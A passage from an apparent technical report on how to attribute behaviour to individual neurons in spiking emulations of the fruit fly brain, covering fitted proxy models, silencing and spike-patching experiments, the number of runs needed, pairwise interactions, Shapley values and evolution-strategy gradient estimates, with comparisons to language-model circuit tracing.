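Silencing a component in the proxy is safer than differentiating with respect to it. The effect of silencing is the difference between an intact run and a silenced run, so if the proxy is within e of the emulation on both, its estimate of the effect is off by at most 2e. This bound requires the proxy to be accurate on the silenced run too, which is the best reason to include perturbed runs in the fit.

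Proxies have one advantage over the derivatives in earlier sections. A proxy fitted to MN9's average spike count can learn the slope of that average, which backpropagation through individual runs misses. The analyst can check a sample of the proxy's slopes by changing the corresponding weights in the emulation by a few percent and averaging over enough runs to detect the change in spike count.

### Different internals, same behaviour

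The earlier example of two groups of synapses, either of which can cause the spike, shows why normal runs aren't enough. Let A and B be 1 when a group fires and 0 when it is silent. All five of these proxies fit the normal runs perfectly:

| Formula for the spike count | Both fire | A silenced | B silenced | Gradient for A when both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
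| (A + B) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B − A × B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *What the emulation does* | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |

Silencing each group once rules out every formula except A + B − A × B. Integrated gradients on that formula, with both groups rising together from 0 to 1, attributes half a spike to each group. This attribution is reasonable, and the method couldn't produce it on the emulation itself.

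Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found the same problem in fitted networks in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They built two artificial circuits, each with two areas of 250 spiking neurons. Signals travelled only from one area to the other in the first circuit, but in both directions in the second. They designed the circuits so that matching neurons had nearly the same average activity, then fitted networks to 1,000 trials from each.

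Next, they shut down the downstream area in both the circuits and the fitted networks. In the one-way circuit this couldn't affect the upstream area, and in the two-way circuit it changed how often that area became active by only 3 percentage points. But in networks of smooth units with unrestricted wiring, the upstream area became active on every trial. These networks' error, averaged over shutting down and stimulating the downstream area, was 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for spiking networks with more realistic wiring.

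The table gives the distance between the upstream activity of each fitted network and that of the real circuit. Lower is better.

| Fitted network | One-way circuit, normal | One-way circuit, perturbed | Two-way circuit, normal | Two-way circuit, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth units, unrestricted wiring | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Smooth units, realistic wiring | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
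| Spiking units, realistic wiring | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Spiking units, wiring realistic except for signs | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |

The network that best fit normal trials was among the worst under perturbation. Smooth units did not cause this, because they did about as well as spiking ones when the wiring was realistic. In the realistic wiring, each neuron only excites or only inhibits others, inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area, and connections between areas are sparse.

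This is encouraging for an emulation, where the analyst knows every connection and its sign. Sourmpis and colleagues also used gradients from a fitted network to choose a few neurons to stimulate, and stimulating them changed the movement of a simulated mouse. This is direct but limited evidence that a proxy's gradients can predict a perturbation's effect.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, train a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. They find that the connections alone often don't determine the student's dynamics. According to the abstract of Beiran's talk on World Wide, recordings from a small subset of neurons can resolve this, and Dhawan adds that the subset must be well chosen.

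Those recordings are difficult to get in an animal, but in an emulation the analyst can record every neuron, so step 4 fits internal activity as well as the readout.

The number of free parameters matters too. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) keeps the fly's wiring diagram but trains the strength of each connection, and the resulting network learns to add numbers such as 38 and 45. If the fly's wiring can learn arithmetic this way, a proxy with equally free strengths could probably reproduce a feeding response in many ways unrelated to how the emulation produces it. Holding the strengths at the emulation's values and fitting only a gain and threshold for each cell type allows far fewer of these alternatives.

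A proxy trained only on behaviour has the most room to differ internally from the emulation. Karaneen and colleagues (2026) retrained sets of flyvis models and, according to Dhawan's summary, found that models with similar task performance did not reliably reproduce the neural responses seen in experiments. A referee of the original flyvis study, *Connectome constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), had similarly pointed out that some of its models detected motion but failed to reproduce the properties of single neurons. The 50 published models also respond differently to interventions, as a later section describes.

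The same thing happens in recurrent networks with no connection to flies. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares networks trained separately on the same task and identifies four factors that control how much their solutions differ: the task's complexity, the learning regime, the network's width and the constraints on its structure. An analyst should therefore not rely on a single fitted proxy. If a neuron ranks highly in one proxy and near the bottom in another, and both fit equally well, the data have not determined its importance. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because proxies trained on the same runs could share the same mistake.

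### Attempts on spiking networks

The closest existing work is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks* (Jung, 2026, Auckland University of Technology). Jung translates a trained spiking network into a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary feedforward network, with the same weights. Jung then explains the perceptron with SHAP, which scores an input feature by its average effect when added to different combinations of the other features.

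In the first case study, the translated network detected malicious network traffic with up to 87% accuracy, and its explanations resembled those for a perceptron that had never been a spiking network. In the second, the task was to predict people's depression levels from personal data. The explanations mostly attributed the predictions to anxiety and diet, in line with earlier benchmarks.

These comparisons show that the explanations are plausible, but two other networks trained on the same data can rely on the same features while the spiking network relies on different ones. A stronger test would change the highest-scoring features in the spiking network's input and check whether its output changes as the SHAP values predict. In addition, the thesis scores input features, whereas someone analyzing an emulation usually wants scores for its neurons.

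The chaobrain group, which also develops BrainPy, has fitted a spiking model of the whole fly brain to recordings. According to *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, the group's BrainTrace (Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an online learning method to match the resting activity of brain regions and the correlations between them. A proxy would instead be a smooth model fitted to an emulation.

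It does show that researchers can fit a model on this scale. But regional activity is an average over many neurons, and many patterns of single-neuron activity produce the same average. So a proxy fitted only to regional averages would give poorly supported scores for single neurons.

### Attribution graphs already explain a substitute

Researchers who make attribution graphs for language models face the same problem and have a useful way of handling it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic train a replacement model in which simpler features, few of them active at once, perform the computation of some of the original layers. The graph describes this replacement model rather than the original neurons, which often respond to many unrelated things.

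When the replacement was used on its own, its most likely next word (or word fragment) matched the original's in only about half of cases. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term at every replaced layer and position in the text, equal to the original layer's output minus the replacement's. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. With these corrections, the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt.

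Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because nothing in the replacement model explains their origin. If much of the output traces back to these nodes, the graph explains little of how that output was produced.

An analyst can likewise add error terms to a proxy for an emulation. If a neuron fires ten times in a time bin and the proxy predicts eight, the analyst adds an error term of two so that the next neurons in the proxy receive the right input. If 30% of MN9's score then traces back to error terms, the analyst should report that 30% as unexplained rather than divide it among the neurons.

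Ameisen and colleagues point out that a replacement corrected to match the original on one prompt may still work differently. If the analyst silences an upstream neuron, the proxy's error term stays at two, although the true discrepancy might now be zero or five. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also perturb the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts. This check is just as necessary for an emulation, and its results are easier to interpret when each unit of the proxy corresponds to one neuron.

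### Learning from interventions

The main reply to these objections is to train the proxy on interventions from the start. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) does this to explain language models that predict star ratings from restaurant reviews. Its dataset pairs reviews with versions in which a person has changed one thing, such as the opinion of the food.

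Their proxy learns two tasks. The first is to give an ordinary review the same rating as the original model does. For the second, the researchers replace the part of the proxy's internal activity assigned to food with the corresponding activity from another review, and the proxy must give the rating that the original model gives to the edited review. This trains it to predict the effect of the change as well as the rating. On this dataset, causal proxy models predicted such effects better than earlier explanation methods did.

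The researchers chose which part of the proxy would represent food, so its location there isn't evidence of where the original model represents food. This problem doesn't arise with an emulation if each unit of the proxy corresponds to one neuron. The analyst can silence a neuron in the emulation, silence the matching unit in the proxy, and train the proxy to match the emulation's result.

*Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* applies this approach to real flies. It uses knockout training to model how male flies respond to what they see while courting. The researchers silenced different types of visual neurons and recorded the flies' behaviour. Whenever they trained the model on data from flies with a silenced type, they also switched off the matching model unit.

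The researchers fitted the model without any neural recordings. When they later recorded from five of the neuron types, the model's predictions largely matched the neurons' responses to artificial stimuli. The perturbation data provided information about the neurons' activity that normal behaviour alone might not have.

The researchers chose those five types because silencing them noticeably changed courtship, so they tested the neurons for which knockout training should work best. If silencing a neuron changes nothing, perhaps because another neuron takes over, the model learns much less about what that neuron does. In the fly's feeding circuit, where stronger stimulation seems to activate redundant paths, the training set would need to include perturbations of several neurons at once.

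A proxy trained on interventions is useful only for predicting perturbations that nobody has run in the emulation, because the effects of the others are already known. About 377 neurons are active in the fly model's sugar response, so silencing each one is manageable, and a proxy would add little. But those neurons form 70,876 pairs. An analyst could silence each neuron individually, then silence a few thousand pairs, hold out several hundred of those pairs for testing, and fit the proxy to the rest of the data. If the proxy predicts the held-out pairs well, its predictions can help the analyst choose which untested pairs to run in the emulation.

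## Silencing, stimulating and replacing single components

An analyst who fits a proxy still has to check its predictions by changing components in the emulation itself. This method also works without a proxy, because it directly measures what the emulation does when one part changes. But each component usually needs many runs, because the stimulus is random and a single comparison can mislead.

### The procedure

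1. Run the emulation up to the moment when the test should start, and save its complete state. This includes every neuron's voltage, input drive and remaining refractory time, and any spikes still on their way to other neurons.
2. Generate the stimulus spikes in advance and store them.
3. Run the intact emulation from the saved state. Record the readout and, if there is room, every spike.
4. Restore the saved state, change one component, and run again with the same stimulus spikes.
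5. Subtract the intact readout from the changed one.
6. Repeat from step 2 with new stimulus spikes until the average difference is precise enough.

The change in step 4 can be silencing a neuron, stimulating it with extra spikes at a chosen rate, or replacing its spikes with others. Running step 4 once with no change is a useful check, because the difference should be exactly zero. If it isn't, either the saved state is incomplete or the software is adding numbers in a different order each time, which can happen on graphics processors.

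Saving the network's state matters because two runs with identical stimuli could differ greatly depending on what happened before they started. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the Shiu model's parameters. If their network starts silent and receives no odour, none of its Kenyon cells (neurons that encode odours) fire, but after even a weak odour, about 67% keep firing once the odour has gone.

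Every component can be compared with the same intact runs, but if those runs happen to have unusually high spike counts, every component will look important. Matching each changed run to the intact run with the same stimulus spikes reduces this error.

### Inserting spikes from another run

Activation patching in a language model replaces the activity at a particular layer and word position with the activity at the same place in another run. A spiking neuron's activity is a list of spike times, so two runs of an emulation can be aligned only by time.

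The analyst can easily insert the recorded spikes by blocking the neuron's own output and adding an artificial source that has the same outgoing connections and fires at the recorded times. To test the setup, the analyst can insert the neuron's own spikes from the same run, which should change nothing. The inserted spikes don't respond to the rest of the network, so patching cuts any feedback loop that runs through the neuron.

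Timing is the harder problem. The 170-synapse neuron from the earlier example can't fire without the upstream neuron that supplies 20 of its synapses. Solving the equations for different arrival times shows that it fires only if the upstream spike arrives no more than about 16 ms before the volley through the other 150 synapses or 8 ms after it.

Suppose the upstream neuron fires 20 times a second under both sugar and water, at random times that are unrelated between the two runs. If the analyst inserts its water spikes into the sugar run, the chance that one of them falls within the 24 ms range is about 38%, so the 170-synapse neuron loses roughly 60% of its spikes. This loss comes only from the mismatched timing, since the upstream neuron fires at the same rate for both tastes, but it looks like evidence that the upstream neuron carries information specific to sugar.

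To measure this error, the analyst can run a control that inserts the neuron's spikes from a second sugar run with different random input. In the example, the control also removes about 60% of the spikes, so none of the effect is specific to sugar. Patching a group of neurons together, all from the same run, also helps because it preserves their timing relative to each other, though not relative to neurons outside the group.

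### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose MN9 fires about 20 times in a one-second run. This is realistic, since Asis lists a rate of 19.4 spikes per second for the original fly model under sugar stimulation at 50 spikes per second. If the spikes follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently at random, the variance of the count equals its average, so the variance is also about 20.

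The standard error of the difference between two averages depends on the number of runs in each condition, n, and on the correlation r between the counts in matched runs:

```
standard error = √( 2 × variance × (1 − r) / n )
```

For a standard error of one spike, this gives:

| Correlation between matched runs | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent runs) | 40 |
| 0.1 | 36 |
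| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 4 |

Pairing helps because the random stimulus raises or lowers both counts together, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared variation. At a correlation of 0.9, four pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 40 independent runs per condition.

Four pairs are still too few for most purposes, because four differences don't give a reliable estimate of the standard error, and a standard error of one spike is too large to detect a loss of one spike. An 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual 5% significance level requires about 310 independent runs per condition, or 31 pairs at a correlation of 0.9.

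The variance may not match the Poisson assumption either. Asis reports that one motor neuron's rate varied by roughly 4 to 6 spikes per second between random seeds under strong stimulation. With a standard deviation of 5, the required number of independent runs rises from 40 to 50. One of Asis's benchmark tests failed because the rate dropped by 5.2 spikes per second, exceeding the preset tolerance of 2. That drop is within the seed-to-seed variation, so the failure is weak evidence about the emulation.

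We can use the same arithmetic to check Shiu and colleagues' 80% rule for calling a neuron required. With 30 independent runs per condition, an average of 19.4 spikes and Poisson variance, a neuron with no effect would meet this criterion by chance about once in 12,000 tests. If the variance were twice as large, this would happen about once in 260 tests, or nearly one false result among 200 neurons. So random variation is a minor worry at 50 spikes per second, unless the counts vary much more than Poisson counts would. The rule is more likely to miss real effects smaller than 20%.

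Chaos can remove the advantage of pairing. If two runs match for the first 100 ms and vary independently for the remaining 900 ms, they share only about a tenth of their variance, so their correlation is about 0.1 and the analyst needs 36 pairs instead of four. But spike counts can stay correlated after the exact spikes diverge. A burst of sugar input raises MN9's count in both runs, even if MN9 fires at different moments in each. Pairing therefore loses its advantage when the time window is much longer than the runs take to diverge and, in addition, most of the variation in the count comes from the network's own activity rather than from the stimulus.

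An analyst can measure this with a pilot of 10 or 20 pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair differ only by one deleted spike in a neuron with no strong route to MN9. The average difference should be near zero, and the spread of the differences shows how many pairs the real experiment needs. Pairing takes no more runs than independent sampling, so it is usually worth using even when the correlation is low.

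### The feeding and grooming experiments

Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar-sensing neurons on the left side at 10 to 200 spikes per second, which activated 45 neurons at the lowest rate and 455 at the highest. They then stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone to see which could make MN9 fire, and silenced each one during sugar stimulation to see which were required for MN9 to fire. Of the 47 neurons that could make MN9 fire, only 14 were also required.

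In living flies, too, neurons can trigger a behaviour without being necessary for it. According to *Segmentally repeated ventral nerve cord circuits drive different leg rubbing behaviors*, stimulating certain nerve-cord neurons makes a fly rub its legs together, but silencing them doesn't stop a dusty fly from doing so. An attribution score based on stimulation would therefore be high for these neurons, while one based on silencing would be close to zero.

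Shiu and colleagues repeated the procedure with water-sensing neurons and found 39 neurons that could make MN9 fire, nine of which were also required. The table lists the main feeding comparisons with living flies.

| Comparison | Checks | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Do ten known cell types respond to sugar? | 10 | 10 |
| Does stimulating each of those types extend the proboscis? | 10 | 8 |
| Does silencing reduce the response to sugar? (Only the five types that flies need) | 5 | 3 |
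| Does stimulating each of 106 types lift the rostrum? | 106 | 101 |
| Do two further types respond to water? | 2 | 2 |
| Does silencing reduce the response to water? | 11 | 9 |

Only 14 of the 106 types in the screen lifted the rostrum in living flies, so predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. The two silencing rows come closest to testing an attribution, and the model was right in 12 of those 16 cases. The sample is small, and the sugar row omits the types that flies can do without, so the true accuracy could be well above or below 75%.

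Some of the errors have likely explanations. In living flies, stimulating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis. In the model it does nothing, because Phantom is inhibitory and every other neuron is already silent. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom normally frees the neurons that drive MN9 by suppressing another inhibitory neuron. Another cell type, Usnea, matters in flies but not in the model. When the researchers reduced a gene that Usnea needs for processing neuropeptides (slow chemical signals that the model leaves out), the flies behaved as if Usnea were silenced.

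Another of the model's predictions contradicted the earlier view that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low salt. In the model, stimulating these neurons together with the sugar neurons reduced MN9's firing, but did not stop it when the sugar signal was strong. In living flies, activating Ir94e neurons likewise reduced proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution but did not prevent it for a strong one. Activating bitter-sensing neurons did prevent extension to the strong solution.

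To study grooming, Shiu and colleagues stimulated 147 touch-sensing neurons in the antennae, then stimulated and silenced each of the 300 most active neurons. They measured the firing of aDN1 or aDN2, two kinds of descending neuron that trigger antennal grooming. Apart from aDN1 itself, only three neurons reduced aDN1's activity by more than 20% when silenced. All three belong to cell types that *A neural command circuit for grooming movement control* had already identified in living flies. So the procedure picked out a known circuit from a whole brain, given only the circuit's inputs and outputs.

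Silencing can also explain why a neuron doesn't fire. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to aBN1, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, the first group activated aBN1 strongly and the second did not, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Shiu and colleagues found three apparently inhibitory neurons that receive input from the second group and connect to aBN1. Silencing all three in the model allowed the second group to activate aBN1. Nobody had tested this result in flies when the paper came out.

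These results depend on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas with the real wiring it did so in all of them. Raising or lowering the weight per synapse by 30% reduced overall accuracy only to 88% or 85%. But the results also depend heavily on the assumption that the transmitter glutamate is inhibitory. When glutamate was set to excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and false positives in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the fly's neurons probably use glutamate, so getting its sign wrong could reverse many silencing scores.

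### Repeating the experiments in other models

Asis's version of the fly model failed two benchmarks, one of which was the single-neuron silencing test. After Asis dropped connections of fewer than five synapses, MN9 fired only about two spikes per second at the sugar rate used for the test, which left few spikes for silencing to remove. An analyst should check the readout's firing rate in the intact model before silencing anything, and raise the stimulus rate if the readout fires too little. The other failure, the comparison of the two groups of touch-sensing neurons, remains unexplained.

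Asis also tried to repeat a newer silencing result from Christie and colleagues (2026), who used the fly model with stronger synapses. They reported that sugar activated roughly 200 of the brain's 307 PAM neurons, which release dopamine and signal reward, and that silencing a neuron called Fox removed this response. In Asis's runs, at most 17 PAM neurons responded, and silencing Fox made no difference. Asis could not match every setting, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that a silencing effect can depend on modelling details that a paper may not report.

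Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles, using criteria fixed in advance. They stimulated each pathway's starting neurons and measured a known target, then repeated the test in a network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners. A pathway passed only if it worked in the real wiring, failed in the shuffled wiring and matched the animal's behaviour. Seven of the 15 passed.

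Sugar was one of the seven, but MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second at a stimulus rate of 200 and not at all at 100 or below, although the neuron parameters were the same as in the Shiu model. With so few spikes, a silencing experiment would need about 105 independent runs per condition for a 20% drop to equal two standard errors.

Some of their failures would produce misleading attributions. In a living fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the escape jump, partly through an electrical junction with the jump motor neuron. The connectome doesn't include that junction, and the motor neuron doesn't respond until the researchers add a connection by hand. Silencing the giant fibre in the unmodified network would therefore suggest that it plays no part in jumping.

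The APL neuron inhibits Kenyon cells in real flies, but it excites them in the model because software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images misclassified it. Silencing one of the model's two APL cells lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 61%. That result is correct for the emulation, but silencing an inhibitory neuron like APL in a real fly should raise the share.

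Even the sign of a real effect can depend on other activity in the network. DNa02 is a descending neuron that turns a walking fly towards the neuron's own side. When Minnick and colleagues stimulated it in a silent network, the leg motor neurons on that side fired more. When every neuron also received weak random input, stimulating DNa02 made those motor neurons fire less. The second result agrees with real flies, where DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side, although the result narrowly missed the threshold set in advance.

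Minnick and colleagues also put their network in a simulated body. The intact fly reached 95% of odour sources, and a fly with its mushroom body (the brain's centre for odour memory) disabled reached about 11%. Part of this drop reflects the design of the interface, because one of the two fixed rules linking brain and body uses the mushroom body's output to set how sharply the fly turns.

*Centralized brain networks underlie body part coordination during grooming* (Özdil, Arreguit and colleagues, 2024), a study of antennal grooming, went furthest in testing its model's predictions in living flies. The researchers first tested whether a fly needs feedback from its moving body parts to coordinate them. They fixed flies' heads in place or removed their forelegs or antennae, and the remaining parts still moved together. They also replayed recorded movements in a simulated body and changed one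 joint at a time, which nobody can do in a real fly. When they held the simulated head still, the legs touched the antennae with their soft tips instead of the firmer tibiae. The researchers then built a network from the grooming neurons in the connectome and perturbed its cells to find which ones coordinate the movements.

Unlike the Shiu model, this network was trained to reproduce grooming, so it has the weaknesses of a fitted proxy. *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* (John, 2026) reports that the researchers used it to identify ten cell types as likely to be important. When they activated one of these, an inhibitory type called c23, in grooming flies, the flies stopped grooming almost at once. John quotes Özdil calling c23 "essential for grooming behavior", but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that c23 can stop grooming. To show that grooming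 needs c23, the researchers would have to silence it.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Solving all these practical problems would give an analyst an accurate silencing score for every neuron. Jonas and Kording (2017) argue in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that this still wouldn't explain how the brain works. They tested the idea on the processor from an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its switching transistors, forced each one in turn to stay on, and checked whether the console could still draw the first frame of a game.

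Forcing 1,560 of the transistors on stopped all three games tested, and another 200 stopped two. The remaining 186 with any effect stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it depends on a broken one, so these results don't mean that the chip has separate transistors for *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. The results were accurate, but they didn't reveal that the chip has an adder or registers, let alone how it executes a program.

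An analyst could make the same mistake with the fly. If MN9's response to sugar depends on a neuron but its response to water doesn't, that neuron isn't necessarily a "sugar neuron". It may do something general that the water pathway doesn't require at that stimulus strength.

Jonas and Kording provide part of the reply themselves when they say the experiment would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip ran, for example by making it repeat one mathematical operation. An emulation allows something close to this. Shiu and colleagues could drive one kind of taste neuron at a chosen rate, or match sugar and water stimulation so that both made MN9 fire equally often. Their readout, a spike count, was also more informative than whether a game starts, because it can fall by 10% or rise.

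Single neurons in small nervous systems may also be more specialised than transistors. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing a specific visual neuron in a fly, or single interneurons in a nematode worm, can noticeably change behaviour. The grooming experiment supports this, since silencing identified a few neurons that biologists had already linked to grooming.

These replies show that silencing can find the right parts. Jonas and Kording would answer that a list of parts is only the first step towards understanding. The fly evidence doesn't contradict them, because in the grooming experiment most of the explanation of what the neurons do came from earlier work in living flies.

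### From an effect to a mechanism

A silencing result supports a claim such as "In the Shiu model, with the left sugar neurons firing 50 times a second and all other neurons working, blocking this neuron's output for one second lowers MN9's spike count by five, with a standard error of one." Every condition in that claim matters, as DNa02 shows. The result doesn't establish what the neuron computes.

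Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To establish a role, they recommend stating what operation the component performs, then predicting where and when a perturbation should have effects, which downstream quantities should change and which should stay the same. The explanation of why one group of touch neurons fails to activate aBN1 is specific enough to make such predictions. If three inhibitory neurons cancel that group's excitation, silencing those three should reduce the inhibition reaching aBN1 as soon as the touch neurons fire, and should have no effect when the three are already silent.

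The cell type Roundup would be a good test for feeding. Of the neurons that connect directly to MN9, it has the largest silencing effect in the Shiu model. Its input to MN9 could be instructive, meaning that it conveys how strong the sugar is, or only permissive. Silencing Roundup would reduce MN9's firing in both cases.

Replacing Roundup's spikes could show whether information about the sugar's strength reaches MN9 through Roundup or through other neurons. The analyst records Roundup's spikes with the sugar rate at 100 spikes per second, then inserts them while varying the sugar rate from 50 to 200. If MN9's firing still rises with the sugar rate, other neurons must be carrying the information. If MN9's firing stays flat, the information probably travels through Roundup. The analyst would also need to insert Roundup's spikes from a different run at 100, to make sure that mismatched timing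 didn't flatten the response.

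## Finding joint effects with a limited number of runs

Testing neurons one at a time misses those that back each other up, like the two groups of synapses in the earlier example. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger case, in the rate-based simulation described above. Stimulating DNg100, a descending neuron that makes flies walk, made the leg motor neurons fire rhythmically. Silencing an inhibitory interneuron called I1 didn't stop the rhythm, because other inhibitory neurons compensated. But when the researchers reduced the circuit to three interneurons, the rhythm depended on I1.

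Silencing neurons in pairs would reveal some of these backups, but this network has about ten million pairs, and some backups involve more than two neurons. An analyst needs to learn about many combinations from far fewer runs.

### The interaction between two components

Let D be the drop in the readout when the analyst silences a set of components. Mahdavi and colleagues define the interaction between components i and j as:

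```
interaction(i, j) = D(A) + D(A, i, j) − D(A, i) − D(A, j)
```

A is whatever the analyst has already silenced. If that is nothing, D(A) is zero, and the interaction is the damage from silencing both components minus the damage from silencing each one alone. For a readout that is normally 1, four simple circuits give these results:

| How i and j work | Drop without i | Drop without j | Drop without both | Interaction |
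|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| j does harm unless i restrains it | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last two circuits have the same interaction but work differently, so an analyst should report the three drops as well.

An interaction also takes more runs to measure than a single effect, because it combines four averages instead of two. If MN9's spike count has a variance of 20 and the runs are independent, estimating an interaction with a standard error of one spike takes 80 runs in each of four conditions, or 320 in total. Estimating the effect of silencing one neuron with the same precision takes 80 runs in total.

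The value of an interaction depends on which other neurons are working. Mahdavi and colleagues measured interactions in the walking simulation using a rhythm score between 0 and 1. The two excitatory interneurons in the reduced circuit, E1 and E2, had an interaction of −0.89, while I1's interactions with them were only about −0.06 to −0.10. These weak interactions make sense only if the measurement started from the full network, where I1 has backups. In the reduced circuit, losing any one or two of the three interneurons lowers the score by about 0.9, so all three pairs would have an interaction of roughly −0.9.

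Choosing pairs at random wastes most of the runs. When Mahdavi and colleagues tested 24 random pairs elsewhere in the walking network, every interaction was exactly zero.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, treat the components of a nervous system as the players and its performance as the winnings. Let v(S) be the readout when only the components in S are working, measured relative to the readout with all of them silenced. Then:

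```
Shapley(i) = average over all orderings of [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]
```

S contains the components that come before i in the ordering. If either of two groups of synapses can cause a spike on its own, a group adds one spike when it comes first and none when it comes second, so each group scores half a spike. Shapley values need no derivatives, and they always add up to the total, a property called completeness that integrated gradients lose in a spiking network.

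The number of orderings is far too large to test them all, so analysts use a random sample:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Starting from the intact emulation, silence them one after another, and measure the readout each time.
3. Credit each component with the drop that occurred when it was silenced.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the credits.

For the 377 neurons active in the fly's sugar response, 1,000 orders would take about 377,000 runs. One run per condition is enough, because each neuron's score averages 1,000 differences. With a variance of 20 and independent runs, random firing would add a standard error of only 0.2 spikes. (The score also varies with the sample of orders, which adds to the error.)

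Shapley values still don't show how components work together. In the first three circuits in the table, both components score 0.5, whether either one is enough, their effects add, or both are needed. In the fourth, i scores 0.5 and j scores −0.5.

The average also includes many badly damaged networks. In a rate-based simulation of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, Mahdavi and colleagues kept the sensory and motor neurons and silenced a random 40% of the other neurons. This lowered the match with the intact motor response by 0.727 on average, almost as much as silencing all the other neurons (0.746). Much of each random order would therefore compare networks that no longer work. Ordinary silencing is better suited to finding what MN9 needs while everything else is working.

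### Shapley values in worms and a video game

Keinan and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis in 2004 and, according to Kaufman and colleagues, applied it to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies it to stroke damage in 16 regions of the human brain.

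Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which other researchers had destroyed sensory neurons in nematode worms with a laser and tested whether the worms could still find attractive chemicals. Eight pairs of neurons have 256 possible combinations, but the data covered only 31, so they trained a statistical model to predict the rest. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in experiments not used for training. They argue that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because averaging cancels errors unless the model is biased.

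One pair of neurons, ASH, had a negative score, meaning that worms would on average be better at finding the chemicals without it. This fits later evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. They studied a non-spiking network of 19 neurons that had learned to play Space Invaders moderately well. Cutting one neuron's inhibitory connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, yet silencing that whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm.

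The neuron's output meant "do nothing". Cutting the neuron's self-inhibition let one of its inputs overexcite it, so the player stopped moving. Cutting that input as well restored normal play. Neuroscientists have seen similar reversals in cats and people, where a second injury partly undoes the effect of the first.

Using 1,000 random orders, Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the self-inhibition had the highest Shapley value of any connection, while the harmful input had a large negative one. Cutting only that input had made little difference. That result was correct for the intact network, where the input was harmless, although they call the results of single tests biased. The negative Shapley value reflects the harm the input could do after other damage.

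Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated interactions between connections, but they used the opposite sign convention from Mahdavi and colleagues. Two components that back each other up have a positive interaction in one paper and a negative one in the other, so an analyst should check the formulas before comparing published values.

### Changing every neuron at once

Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, estimate a gradient by changing all the parameters at once and running the network forwards. For attribution, the parameters θ could be multipliers on each neuron's outgoing weights, all equal to 1 in the intact emulation. The analyst draws a list of random numbers ε, one per neuron, and does two runs with opposite changes. Patankar and Gowda (2026), in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, give the standard formula:

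```
gradient ≈ 1/(2Pσ) × sum over P lists of [ F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε) ] × ε
```

F is the readout, P is the number of random lists (directions), and σ sets the size of the changes. If strengthening a neuron raises the readout, its random numbers tend to be positive when the difference between the two runs is positive. The effects of the other neurons average out slowly.

To see how slowly, suppose there is no noise and the readout changes linearly with the N multipliers. If g is the true gradient, each direction contributes (g·ε)ε to the average. The part of the average that points along g has a length of about |g|. In each of the other N − 1 dimensions there is a random error with variance |g|²/P, so the total error has a length of about |g|√(N/P). The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore:

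```
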